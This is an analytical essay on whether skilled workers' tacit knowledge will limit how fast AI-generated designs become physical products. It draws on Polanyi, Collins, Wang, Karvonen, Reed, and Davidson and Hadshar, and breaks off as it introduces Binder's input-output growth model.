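# Skilled Workers and Tacit Engineering Knowledge as a Limit on AI-Driven Technological Development

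## What a design leaves out

Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or judge but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Machinists, welders and inspectors rely on it when they turn a design into a physical object. Codified knowledge is recorded in drawings, manuals, formulas, code or data, so others can use it without the person who first had it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn mostly from codified knowledge, and they can now produce engineering designs faster than people can build them. Researchers disagree about the consequences. If much of the knowledge needed to make things is held by a limited number of skilled workers, a large increase in designs may bring only a small increase in working machines. This limit may not last long if AI systems and robots can acquire that knowledge or manage without it.

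A design from an AI system can contain very little besides a shape. *TOOLCAD* (2026) describes an AI agent, a language model that operates software tools, that builds computer models of parts from written requests. Under its instructions, the agent makes most parts by creating a coordinate system, drawing a flat sketch, extruding the sketch into a solid, and adding or subtracting solids where necessary. A shaft, for example, is a circle stretched into a cylinder. None of these steps specifies a machine, a cutting tool or a way of gripping the metal.

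### From drawing to steady production

Almost any machine shop could make a short steel shaft with a screw thread at one end. The drawing gives the shaft's length, diameter and material, and labels the thread "½-20 UNF 2A", which means a nominal diameter of half an inch, twenty threads to the inch, a standard fine-thread series and an ordinary class of fit.

The drawing deliberately omits the method of manufacture. GlobalSpec's *Shop Reference for Students and Apprentices* includes the drafting rule that a drawing should define a part without specifying manufacturing methods, which leaves each shop free to use the machines it has. Other information is left out because a trained reader should already know it. According to ANSI's *What Are the ASME Y14.5 and ASME Y14.100 Standards*, the American standard ASME Y14.5 covers tolerances, the permitted variations in a part's dimensions. eMachineShop,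 a machining company, lists among the standard's rules that dimensions apply at 20 °C, and with the part free of clamping forces, unless the drawing states otherwise. A half-inch steel shaft at 60 °C, still warm from cutting, is about two ten-thousandths of an inch larger than it would be at 20 °C. That hardly matters for this thread, but it could spoil a close fit in a bearing.

The machinist also has to look up the thread label in a handbook. One way to cut an outside thread is with a die, a hardened tool that the machinist turns around the shaft. The machinist must first check that the plain shaft measures between 0.4906 and 0.4987 inch, according to the University of Florida's *Threading on the Lathe*. That range is about a fifth of a millimetre wide, and a shaft near the bottom of it is easier to thread. So a machinist has a reason to aim for the low end when using a die, but may not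 when using another method. All of this knowledge is codified, but none of it appears on the drawing.

Someone must next write a process plan, an ordered list of operations with the tools, settings and ways of holding the part. For the shaft, the plan might be to saw off a length of bar, square the ends, turn the diameter with a roughing cut and then a finishing cut, bevel the end, cut the thread and remove the burrs. Choosing the settings is harder than choosing the order. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how machinists weigh machining time against surface finish, tool wear and accuracy when they choose a tool, a feed rate (how fast the tool travels along the work), a spindle speed and a depth of cut. Each of these choices affects the others.

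Much of this planning is already in tables and software. *MillBill* (2026) describes an AI agent that drafts plans for milling, in which a rotating cutter removes metal. Conventional software first proposes a standard order of operations, suitable cutters, and cutting data from a physical model. The agent searches guidelines, rule tables and a materials database for limits, such as how deep a hole can be for its diameter, and flags conflicts. It then revises the operations, their order, the tools and the settings. A process plan therefore need not depend on one person's memory, though it still has to work on the machine that makes the part.

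A design seldom records every detail of setting up the machine. The US Army manual chapter *Lathes* explains that a lathe holds and rotates the workpiece while a cutting tool advances into it. The textbook chapter *Manual Lathes* lists devices for holding or supporting the work, including three-jaw and four-jaw chucks, face plates, centres, steady rests and follower rests. A plan can name the chuck, but it will seldom record how hard to tighten the jaws on a surface that must stay unmarked, or that a particular lathe's two centres have drifted out of line, making every shaft slightly thicker at one end. The machinist finds the misalignment by taking a trial cut and measuring both ends, then corrects it by moving one of the centres.

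The first piece may then go wrong in a way nobody planned for. One common problem is chatter, a vibration that the cutting itself sustains. *Transfer Learning for Autonomous Chatter Detection in Machining* (2022) notes that chatter leaves a poor finish and can damage the tool or the machine. It also explains that a remedy from one job may fail on the next because changing the overhang, the unsupported length that sticks out, shifts the system's natural frequencies and therefore the chatter frequency. The same shift made it harder to train the paper's chatter-detection software, since data from one set-up did not automatically fit another.

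For chatter, *Introduction to the Metalworking Lathe*, a text that hobby machinists share, recommends lowering the feed and checking the tool's alignment and sharpness. It also recommends light feeds on slender work. This advice is useful, but the reader still has to decide what counts as slender and which remedy to try first. Romero (1990) says that *Machinery Repairman 3 & 2*, a US Navy training manual, teaches theory and "mental skills", while practical experience comes from training on the job and from watching senior repairmen.

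Inspection depends partly on tacit knowledge, although it seems to be the step with the least room for judgement. An inspector can check a thread's major, minor and pitch diameters with gauges, but scratches, burrs and discoloured patches are harder to assess. For *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design* (2021), researchers watched aerospace inspectors with under a year to over ten years of experience work on fan blades and high-pressure turbine shafts. At each action they asked what the inspector was thinking, how the inspector had reached the decision and whether there were alternatives, because ordinary interviews had yielded mainly general, explicit knowledge. The paper also puts the share of tacit knowledge in inspection at "up to 50%". It is hard to see how anyone could measure this, so the figure is better read as a rough judgement that the tacit part is large.

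Steady production of good shafts is a further problem, because tools wear, steel varies from batch to batch, and the person who proved the first piece moves to another job. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, the economist Michael Piore recalls a doctoral project in which he planned to collect and compare the blueprints he expected to arrive with new factory equipment, explaining how to install and run it. Installation turned out to be improvised. The engineers or vendors who supplied a machine acted as its first operators, got it running alongside the plant's own maintenance workers, and gradually handed it over to people with less formal education. Those people came to understand the work differently from the engineers, had great trouble explaining what they did, and often altered the machine to make it easier to run.

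Piore's evidence comes from field observation and does not measure how much the workers' changes were worth. The Swedish ironworks at Horndal, an example Piore cites from the earlier economic literature, gives some indication. Productivity there rose about two percent a year for fifteen years, or roughly a third in all, with no additional capital investment. The usual explanation is that the workforce kept learning. *The meaning of manufacturing know-how* cites a definition that fits such cases, in which know-how is what a qualified operator has and the designers and planners may not. In *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, the technology analyst Dan Wang calls it process knowledge when a whole workforce has it. He separates it from tools and written instructions, much as a cook's experience differs from the stove and the recipe.

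### Why people cannot always tell what they know

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". The London School of Economics paper *Tacit Knowledge* explains that Polanyi had already argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that skilled performers follow rules without knowing them as rules. Written maxims can guide someone who already has a practical grasp of the art, but they cannot replace that grasp. An apprentice picks up the hidden rules by imitating a master, including some that the master could not state. Polanyi concluded that an art nobody practises for a generation is lost altogether, a consequence that matters for industry.

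Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explains tacit knowledge by distinguishing two ways of knowing a thing: attending to it, and relying on it while attending to something else. A batsman relies on the bat while watching the ball, and misses the stroke if he looks at the bat. On this account, a machinist threading the shaft attends to the thread and relies on the pressure in the palms. When asked about the pressure, the machinist has to attend to something that normally goes unnoticed.

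Polanyi answers two objections. The first is that researchers can film a skilled worker and analyse the movements. Polanyi agrees that they can, and that such studies help in training, but replies that the worker had the skill before the study, and that a learner who has practised the separate movements must still discover how to coordinate them. The second is that people do teach skills, so they must be able to convey them. Polanyi replies that instruction leaves a gap which the pupil closes by intelligent effort, and that the teacher could not have told the pupil what they discover in closing it.

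None of this settles whether the knowledge could ever be written down. *Tacit Knowledge* distinguishes a weak reading of Polanyi, on which a skill's rules can work without being stated, from a strong one, on which nobody could state them, and finds that Polanyi moves between the two. A thread gauge replaces judgement by eye or touch with a measurable grading, and Polanyi himself remarked that such expert judgement survives in science and technology only where no one has managed to replace it in this way. His remark is evidence for the weak reading.

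Economists sometimes argue that no set of instructions can ever be complete, a claim quoted in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025). This is probably true, but a factory only needs instructions that are good enough for the people who will read them. A drawing of a shaft, for example, is good enough for a trained machinist but nearly useless to anyone else. The amount of knowledge that must stay in people's heads therefore depends partly on who, or what, is reading the instructions.

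### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins argues that Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" covers three different kinds of knowledge. People confuse them, perhaps because they feel alike to a learner.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could describe but has not. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins explains that people keep secrets, or that an expert does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Much of what scientists had to learn from one another in Collins's early study of laser building was relational. In the machine shop, it would include the fact that the lathe's centres are out of line, which a note taped to the machine would convey. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes the same process across a whole science, where some tacit knowledge gets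 written down as the field matures, though never all of it.

Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle, and for the shaft it might be the ability to feel that a die has started crooked. A written description may not help a learner much in acquiring such a skill, but Collins holds that this knowledge can also in principle be made explicit. Engineers might therefore build it into a machine, for instance with a sensor that measures the twisting force and stops the die in time.

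Collective tacit knowledge lies in a community's practice. For example, people learn the rules of a language by living among its speakers, and those rules change as the speakers do. In Collins's craft example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. The inspector who passes one faint scratch on a shaft and rejects another may be making a similar judgement, since the answer depends on what customers and colleagues accept. Collins thinks no one can make collective tacit knowledge explicit by building incrementally on present knowledge, but he allows that a future discovery might change this.

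The classification matters because each kind of knowledge calls for a different remedy. Better documents and patient interviewing should capture relational knowledge, and better machines might take over somatic knowledge. Collective knowledge is the hardest to transfer, since a newcomer seems to need to join the group that has it. Collins stresses that a single job usually involves all three, so it would be a mistake to label machining only "somatic" or inspection only "collective".

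Other philosophers dispute these categories. *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2015) questions the definition and name of the relational kind. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* rejects the collective kind, arguing that an account of how people understand and interpret one another can explain the same facts without assuming that knowledge belongs to a group. If that is right, the collective kind may be less of a barrier than Collins supposes.

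Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, approaches the second kind from the opposite side. A butcher's best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade already is, which depends on the force behind it. Cheng concludes that no list of if-then rules could capture such a skill, and that bodily skill is therefore impossible, in principle, to write down. This seems too strong, because engineers routinely write equations for quantities that depend on one another. Cheng also argues, independently of that claim, that a neural network can store a skill in its numerical parameters after enough practice or examples, without anyone having stated the rules. Machines might therefore still acquire knowledge that people cannot put into words.

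### What would count as a bottleneck

A bottleneck is an input so scarce that adding more of the other inputs barely raises output. Suppose a shop has one machinist who can take two new parts a day from drawing to approved first piece. The shop will turn out two new parts a day whether the design office sends two drawings a day or uses an AI system to send two hundred. Output would double if the shop added a second machinist of equal skill or halved the time each part takes.

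Real shops can work around a shortage of skilled workers by choosing designs that are easy to make, buying machines that need less attention, or paying more to attract skilled people. They could also run short of other things, such as machine tools, materials, electricity, permits or money. If AI makes designs abundant, something else will limit the number of working products. Skilled workers' tacit knowledge will be that limit only if it is slow to spread, hard to replace, and scarcer, relative to the need for it, than the other things a factory requires.

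## The case that skilled people are the limit

Dan Wang argues in *How Technology Grows* (2018) that process knowledge matters more to industry than tools or written instructions. The main example is chip making. A company with enough money can buy the tools. It can also obtain the instructions, though these are hard to follow without knowing what went into writing them. But it still needs people who know how to store silicon wafers, how to enter a clean room and how much current to apply at each stage of fabrication. Wang expects anyone with detailed instructions but no experience of making chips to fail.

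Wang returns to the example of the cook and the recipe in *Breakneck*, his 2025 book on China and the United States. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Process knowledge to build manufacturing capabilities* (2025), he writes that a complete beginner may make a mess of even a fried egg.

Wang also thinks that new tools and patents grow out of process knowledge, and that without it a country can own many of both and still be unable to create more. He imagines a country that closes its chip plants, dismisses the engineers and changes its mind a few years later. The machines and blueprints are still there, but production does not immediately return to its old level, because the engineers' knowledge has decayed and the workers have to relearn much of it. The example does not establish whether recovery would take two years or twenty.

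Workers maintain process knowledge by practicing it. Wang's example is the Ise Grand Shrine in Japan, a wooden building that its caretakers have torn down and rebuilt every twenty years for about 1,200 years so that older builders can teach younger ones. Few companies could afford to make things only to stay in practice, so a factory usually loses its process knowledge at about the time its orders stop.

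In *Breakneck*, Wang writes that skilled workers' knowledge lies partly in "the pattern of their relationships to other technical workers". Someone in the Chinese city of Shenzhen might work at an iPhone plant one year and for a rival phone maker the next, then start a drone company. An engineer quoted in the book recalls that when Apple suddenly needed an unusual screw, people would find a supplier by asking around until somebody knew somebody whose cousin could make a few hundred thousand.

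In Statecraft's interview *Leninist Technocracy with Grand Opera Characteristics*, Wang calls these pools of labour the biggest part of China's manufacturing advantage. According to *Breakneck*, China has more than a hundred million manufacturing workers and the United States about 13 million. However, in his *2025 letter* Wang says that advanced industries do not need many millions of workers, and points to South Korea's success in electronics despite its shrinking population. Wang's two statements are compatible if the advantage comes from workers' experience and how easily they move between firms. In that case, the eightfold difference in headcount is a poor measure of how scarce skill is.

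Andy Grove, a former chief executive of the chip maker Intel, made a similar argument in a 2010 magazine essay that Wang quotes. US companies had moved manufacturing and a good deal of engineering abroad while continuing to invent at home. Grove thought the inventing would not last, because people who mass-produce a product learn things that its inventors need for the next one. By moving this work, he wrote, "we broke the chain of experience that is so important in technological innovation".

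The most advanced suppliers of robot arms and machine tools are in Japan, Germany and Switzerland. Wang attributes America's weak position in industrial robots to the departure of its factories, since engineers cannot easily design automation for processes they never see. If he is right, a shortage of manufacturing experience would also slow the building of machines meant to replace it. But Wang infers the cause from the pattern, and good local toolmakers could instead have helped factories survive. His figures for Tesla are also ambiguous. A worker at a Tesla plant in China produces an average of 47 vehicles a year, compared with 20 in California, but Wang credits much of the difference to heavier automation.

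### When AI supplies the designs

Wang says someone at a San Francisco party told him that nobody needs to worry about the future of manufacturing "because AI will solve it for us". He accepts that AI is powerful, but warns against using it as an excuse to put off building industrial capacity. He argues that Chinese workers make technical improvements on the factory floor every day because that is where the problems appear. He compares Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker that announced an electric car in 2021 and began delivering it in 2024, with Apple, which spent ten years and $10 billion trying to build a car before giving up. Apple almost certainly had enough money and designers, but it may have decided that cars were a poor business, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

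In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama supposes for the sake of argument that machines will exceed human intelligence, but doubts that explosive economic growth would follow. He thinks something other than a lack of intelligence now limits growth. A smart machine might plan a better mousetrap, but someone has to fabricate it. Designers develop new products through a long cycle of trying an idea, seeing it fail and changing the design. Fukuyama holds that no superintelligence could simulate material objects well enough to avoid this cycle. He suspects that people have drawn the wrong lesson from software companies, which can grow without fabricating untested devices, while makers of physical goods reach diminishing returns much sooner.

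The claim about simulation is too strong. Adam Karvonen, in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, shares much of Fukuyama's outlook but points out that existing software accurately simulates most computer-controlled machining. Many other manufacturing processes have no good simulation. A safer claim is that simulation greatly reduces the number of physical trials for some processes but hardly reduces it for others.

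Fukuyama's argument also covers obstacles other than a lack of skill. He discusses water supply in the cities of poor countries, where people already know what a good system looks like. More pipefitters would not remove the obstacles there, which are residents who will not pay more, unions that fear job losses, a finance minister with other priorities and, in some places, armed gangs that resell water.

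Karvonen is an AI researcher who has also worked as a machinist, making prototype rocket-engine parts among other things. He forecasts an "automation gap window", a period of unknown length in which AI automates much office work but leaves skilled physical jobs largely untouched. He disagrees with Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who had predicted that AI would automate nearly all jobs at about the same time. One reason is that the leading models of early 2025 could not plan the machining of one fairly simple part. Another is the way machinists learn.

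According to Karvonen, machinists don't write down everything they know because it would take too long, not because they want to keep it secret. Recording every consideration behind a single set-up would take far longer than training a newcomer at the machine, and the newcomer could then adapt to other jobs. Programmers don't record all their reasoning either, but they leave behind code and a history of changes that a model can learn a great deal from. The equivalent detail in a machine shop is in the contact between tool and metal, which is very difficult to digitise.

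Trial and error would be a costly substitute. Karvonen did thousands of dollars' worth of damage in his early years, and lost his employers tens of thousands more in revenue by working slowly. Some faults, such as rot from bad waterproofing, take years to show, so an AI system learning from results might not detect its mistakes for a long time.

Karvonen is unsure how long the gap will last. AI systems that do AI research might find ways to learn from far fewer examples, and developers have not explored simulated data thoroughly. If the gap persists, he expects manufacturing to become a bottleneck in technology and defence, which would favour countries with a strong industrial base, such as China.

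Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automated AI research would not close such gaps quickly, because AI systems become good at what they can practise and most jobs give them nothing to practise on. Reed therefore rejects the view that AI systems will improve themselves inside data centres until they are better than people at everything. Their training data contains plenty of advice on how to negotiate, for instance, but hardly any step-by-step records of people negotiating. Reed compares the usual training for such jobs to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because the code people have left online is the work itself.

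Reed argues that more efficient learning would not help where there is no relevant data, and that simulated practice would not help because developers could not tell whether a system was really improving. Even in programming, according to Reed, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one widely used test. The essay's title alludes to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Reed also considers whether AI researchers could invent a method for learning rapidly on the job, but doubts that they could tell a good method from a bad one without a varied supply of real problems.

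Most of Reed's examples come from outside manufacturing, but a footnote on designing military drones is closely related to it. Reed thinks AI could already help people design drones better and faster, but is highly sceptical that even a much later model could design a superior drone from start to finish without advice from the front line and without seeing its first prototypes crash.

Reed calls some of this guesswork. A new employee also starts with no data about the shop, but picks it up over months, so the argument holds only if AI systems both lack this knowledge at first and learn it slowly on site. The argument is stronger about where AI systems must learn. If they have to learn in working factories, AI companies need access, and the firms that own the factories can bargain over it. Reed does not think this will hold AI back forever, and expects the world to look far from normal in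 fifty years.

### The argument in premises

None of these writers makes the whole argument, but it can be assembled from their claims:

1. Making things reliably takes tacit knowledge as well as designs, instructions and machines. Cases in which people received the documents and equipment but no training can test this.
2. Individuals and groups of colleagues hold that knowledge, so a firm must hire them or learn from them. The same cases bear on this premise, particularly where a project recovered only after experienced people arrived.
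3. The knowledge moves slowly. The writer Brian Potter, whom a review in American Affairs quotes, observes that even moving a production method from a pilot plant to a full-scale one means adapting it, which can take a lot of time and money. The test is how fast firms and countries have built a skilled workforce when they urgently needed one.
4. AI systems that learn mainly from text lack the knowledge. Researchers can check this by giving AI systems practical problems and robots skilled manual work.
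5. Therefore AI will produce designs faster than factories can turn them into working products. This depends on whether skill shortages limit production today, and on how much one scarce input can slow a whole economy.

Besides the four premises above, the conclusion requires that nobody finds an easy way around the missing knowledge, such as choosing designs that need less of it. Even if designs advanced faster than production, production could still grow very fast, in which case skilled workers would be a limit but wouldn't slow development much.

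Fukuyama and Wang support different parts of the argument. Fukuyama's point about physical trials doesn't depend on a shortage of skilled workers, because testing a new engine takes time whoever does it. Wang's point would hold even if AI had never been invented.

There is little evidence on how hard particular technologies are to build. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* notes that people rarely work this out, and it questions the idea that futuristic technologies are held back mainly by a shortage of extremely capable workers, which AI could fill. The lack of evidence is a problem for both sides, because nobody can say how much practical skill a machine will require without knowing roughly what building it involves.

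### Objections and replies

Perhaps workers' knowledge is only undocumented, and someone could write it down if it were worth the trouble. Wang's 2018 description of process knowledge as "hard to write down" allows for this, but in a 2025 podcast from the Center on Global Energy Policy he called it "impossible to write down". Karvonen's account fits the milder claim, with cost as the obstacle. If cost is the obstacle, cheaper recording would weaken the case that skilled people are the limit. Reed mentions that an AI company could build its own factories and pay the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but replies that this would be expensive and would make AI progress depend on the pace of real work.

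A defender of this view might add that video of a machinist starting a die shows the hands but not the pressure in the palms, so whoever makes the recording must already know what to measure. This is a fair reply about bodily skill, but it does not apply to facts such as a lathe's misaligned centres, which anyone could write down once they had a reason to.

Another objection comes from Willy Shih, whose essay helped prompt Wang's. He argues that toolmakers have already built most process knowledge into their machines. Wang answers that a few countries still dominate semiconductors and aviation, and that countries' incomes have kept diverging even though any firm with enough capital can buy the same advanced machinery. This is weak evidence, since countries also differ in courts, banks, electricity supply and much else.

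A better reply, from a reader's comment under Wang's essay, is that toolmakers now sell ongoing help with maintenance and process design along with their machines. The knowledge is therefore still in people, but many of them work for the toolmaker. Because one toolmaker can serve many factories, skill may spread faster than Wang supposes.

Wang also acknowledges that manufacturing employment has fallen in Germany too, though he admires the country for preserving its industrial skills. He argues that Germany lost jobs mostly in lower-value work such as textiles and gained them in chemicals, cars and machinery. That seems reasonable, but it means that headcount is a poor measure of process knowledge. The fall in US manufacturing employment, from nearly 20 million in 1979 to about 12 million in 2018, therefore does not by itself measure how much of that knowledge the country lost.

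Two reviewers of *Breakneck* largely accept Wang's account. One of them, Richard Jones, adds Britain in *What makes a manufacturing superpower?* as an example of a country that lost technological capacity when it lost process knowledge. He has a reservation, which is that Wang says little about the link between Chinese science and Chinese factories. Jones finds the strength of that link hard to judge himself. If it is close, a faster supply of ideas might help industry more than Wang's emphasis on the factory floor implies.

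The economist Arnold Kling, who reviewed the book for Econlib, traces the idea to Alfred Marshall. Marshall wrote in 1890 that where one trade dominates a place, its mysteries are "as it were in the air" and children pick up many of them without noticing. Kling compares process knowledge to capital because it earns a return. But the comparison also suggests that a country short of process knowledge can invest in more.

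By Wang's account, American companies spent two decades building up the skills of Chinese workers and suppliers. Tesla's first cars from Shanghai appeared in 2019, and profits at its Chinese rival BYD fell by 42 percent. By 2023 BYD was the world's largest maker of electric vehicles, partly because it could use the toolmakers Tesla had invested in. Process knowledge can evidently move between countries when experienced people go with it and the learners already know a related trade. Even so, the transfer took two decades, which would be a long delay in putting a finished design into production.

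## The case that AI will get around the shortage of skill

Human teachers, such as those who trained China's suppliers, can each teach only a few people at a time. An AI system that knew a trade could advise every worker in a country at once. With good enough robots, it could do the work itself. People who expect AI to get around the shortage of skill rely on these two possibilities, usually in that order.

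*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems become better than people at research and other office work while factories still depend on human hands. The AI systems then design capable general-purpose robots and manage the people who build them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect production to speed up fairly gradually at this stage. Once robots can build more robots without human labour, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an industrial explosion, meaning rapid growth in physical production that feeds on itself.

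### Workers under AI direction

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) give the most detailed account of the human stage, which they call AI-directed labour, in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough research note. Manual workers wear sensors, which could be ordinary phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI system watches and gives each worker specific advice in real time. It also uses the recordings to find better ways of running whole factories. On a complicated project, it tracks everyone's work and adjusts the plan as they go. Davidson and Hadshar think this will probably come before automated factories because it doesn't require better robots, and that its pace will depend on regulation and on how readily people adapt.

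Such a system could help a novice a lot with the threaded shaft. It could look up the right diameter, detect from a trial cut that the lathe's centres are out of line, and tell the novice which one to move. If the tool began to chatter, the system could suggest a remedy and check whether it worked. Much of a machinist's experience is knowing what to check next, and the system can convey that through an earpiece.

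Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains:

| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times | Differences in pay, and in output among people in the same job |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times | Differences in productivity among firms |
| More manual workers | about 2 times | Office workers change jobs; no data given |

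The product is 12, which they round down to 10.

For workers, Davidson and Hadshar note that US labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour. They also cite two studies of how much output varies among people in the same job. In the first, which covered mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the mean. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best of 700, would produce 1.6 times the mean. The second study implies 1.9 times for such a worker. They round up because AI might take people beyond the best of today's workers.

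For firms, Davidson and Hadshar draw on three papers that imply a gain of 1.7 to 3.7 times from raising a firm's productivity by two standard deviations. They stop at two standard deviations because AI could quickly improve a firm's planning but, without advanced robots, could do much less to improve its equipment. For the last gain, they say only that office workers moving to manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones "could easily" double output again.

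Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of the gain from better-run firms looks too high. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, examines the same question in the third part of a 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. US statistics show that a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50 percent more output from its inputs than the average plant. On the same figures, a plant two standard deviations above average would get about 1.8 times the average, which is near the bottom of Davidson and Hadshar's range. The larger disagreement is about how much of the gap AI could close. Binder uses research that attributes about a third of the spread to management, research, information technology and workers' education, which AI could plausibly supply. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. Closing that third of the gap would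 raise an average plant's output by little more than 10 percent.

Doubling the number of manual workers would not double output unless the new workers had machines to use. Factories could add shifts, but many power stations and some other plants already run most of the week. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything, and finds that staffing every plant around the clock would raise that rate by about 40 percent. This suggests, roughly, that existing equipment could produce about 40 percent more. Building sites could probably absorb more new workers than machine shops, because people there do more of the work with hand tools.

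Suppose that advice closed half the gap between an average worker and one who produces 1.6 times as much, that better management added 10 percent, and that extra shifts added 40 percent. Output would roughly double. These numbers are guesses too, and they leave out any new equipment, but they show how heavily the tenfold figure depends on its most generous assumptions. Multiplying the gains may also count some of them twice, since a firm can be productive because it hires and trains good workers. Elsewhere in the note, when Davidson and Hadshar estimate how much AI could speed up the building of robots, they reject the sixfold gain from better workers and firms as too aggressive and use two to four times instead.

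Another problem is that studies of output measure how much workers differ, but not why. If the best welder in 700 is fast because of steady hands, telling the others what that welder does will not make them equally fast. Polanyi's example of the batsman suggests that a learner who has to keep listening to corrections about their hands is not yet performing skilfully. AI advice might shorten the practice such skills require, but it seems unlikely to replace it.

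Displaced office workers are the hardest case because the studies cover only people whom firms had already hired and trained for the job. The studies don't show how quickly a former accountant could reach even average performance. For the tenfold estimate to hold, newcomers would have to do roughly as well as experienced workers whom AI had already made twice as productive. Some could be useful within days, moving materials or loading machines, but few could weld a pressure vessel, and their mistakes would cost money while they learned.

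AI direction could still do much to ease the shortage of skill, even if total output only doubled. In the earlier example of a shop that could approve only two new parts a day, the limit was one machinist's time. If much of that time goes on deciding how to hold the part and what to change after a bad cut, an AI system could make those decisions for several less experienced people working in parallel. This would help shops that lack judgement more than shops that lack manual skill. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that the arrangement might reduce workers' freedom, which could make skilled people reluctant to accept it.

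### Machines in place of hands

Davidson and Hadshar treat AI-directed labour as a one-time gain, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Further growth would need robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse identify control and cost as the two main barriers to capable robots, and expect both to fall. Control depends largely on better AI. Cost should fall with experience, as it did for solar panels, whose price dropped by around 20 percent each time total installed capacity doubled. If robots followed the same pattern, expanding production to a billion a year would cut their cost by about 97 percent.

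Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the ability to control machinery will arrive along with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Remote work includes both mechanical engineering and animation, and an AI system that could do all remote work would need real-time control, spatial reasoning, and the ability to predict how objects behave and to keep learning. Binder concludes that such a system could also operate machinery.

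This depends on what counts as remote work. Steering a robot arm from another room is a remote job, and people already do it. If AGI must do that job as well as a skilled person, it can control robots by definition, but no system will qualify as AGI until it has learned skilled manual work. If remote work means only desk work, Binder is making a prediction. Reed's argument about missing data counts against that prediction, because an engineer's files contain little about what a cut feels like when it starts to go wrong.

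The claim about hardware is stronger. Industrial arms have been more precise and powerful than human arms for over fifty years, but they could not see or plan, so engineers had to program every movement in advance at great expense. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used remote machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Binder also points to amputees who farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch.

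In all the cases with a human operator, the skill came from the person. These cases are good evidence that simple hands are enough for someone who already knows the job, but they don't show how a machine would learn it. Binder adds that remote control was worthwhile only where people could not be present. That may be because an operator still had to be paid, as Binder implies, or because working through a machine is slow. If it is slow, robots would occupy a lathe or a building site for longer than people do and lose some of their cost advantage.

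Machines might also need less skill than people do, because engineers can redesign production around them. Binder says manufacturing demands dexterity today because people designed every process for workers with hands. A robot doesn't have to grip a tool if the tool is part of its arm. To thread a shaft, a computer-controlled lathe can use a pointed tool that moves in step with the shaft's rotation, so nobody has to feel whether a die has started crooked. However, someone has to work out the new process and make it reliable. If Wang is right that engineers cannot easily automate processes they never see, redesigning a whole industry would require a lot of process knowledge.

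Binder sees cost as a smaller obstacle. A humanoid robot uses roughly the same kinds of parts as a car, and should cost tens of thousands of dollars if companies make it in similar numbers. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night in place of labour costing $30 an hour would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks, if it worked as fast as a person. At half the speed, it would still pay for itself in twelve weeks.

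### How fast machines could copy themselves

Davidson and Hadshar give a simple estimate of how fast automated production could grow, using an approach they credit partly to Binder. In 2022, US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output were more buildings and equipment, manufacturers could double the amount they have in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this estimate to about a year, mainly because they expect AI to manage factories better.

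The obvious weakness is that some products, such as breakfast cereal and furniture, can't be used to build a factory. Binder addresses this with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection came within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed US tables cover 2017 and distinguish about 400 industries.

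Suppose that in an economy with only one product, a machine worth $100 makes $80 worth of new machinery in a year. Production uses up $10 worth of the new machinery, and another $10 worth replaces what wears out. The remaining $60 worth is added to the stock and used immediately. The stock therefore grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and, with continuous compounding, doubles in about 1.2 years.

With 400 industries, Binder needs three sets of numbers for each one. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* takes them from government statistics:

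1. The goods the industry uses up for each dollar of output, such as the steel and electricity in a dollar's worth of cars.
2. The buildings and equipment it needs for each dollar of yearly output. Binder includes a share of public roads, water systems and power utilities.
3. The goods it must buy each year to replace what wears out. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, and structures 2 to 4 percent.

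Binder then replaces the workers. Every industry buys computing in proportion to its wage bill, and robots in proportion to the part of that bill that pays for physical work. Nobody consumes anything, so whatever remains after production and repairs becomes new capacity. If x is the list of every industry's output, the whole system is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where A holds the goods used up, D the replacements, B the buildings and equipment, and g is the growth rate. Only one value of g lets every industry produce a positive amount while all of them grow in step. It is the fastest rate the economy can sustain, and economists name it after the mathematician John von Neumann. The same calculation shows how large each industry has to be.

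The table shows how the doubling time lengthens as Binder makes the calculation more realistic.

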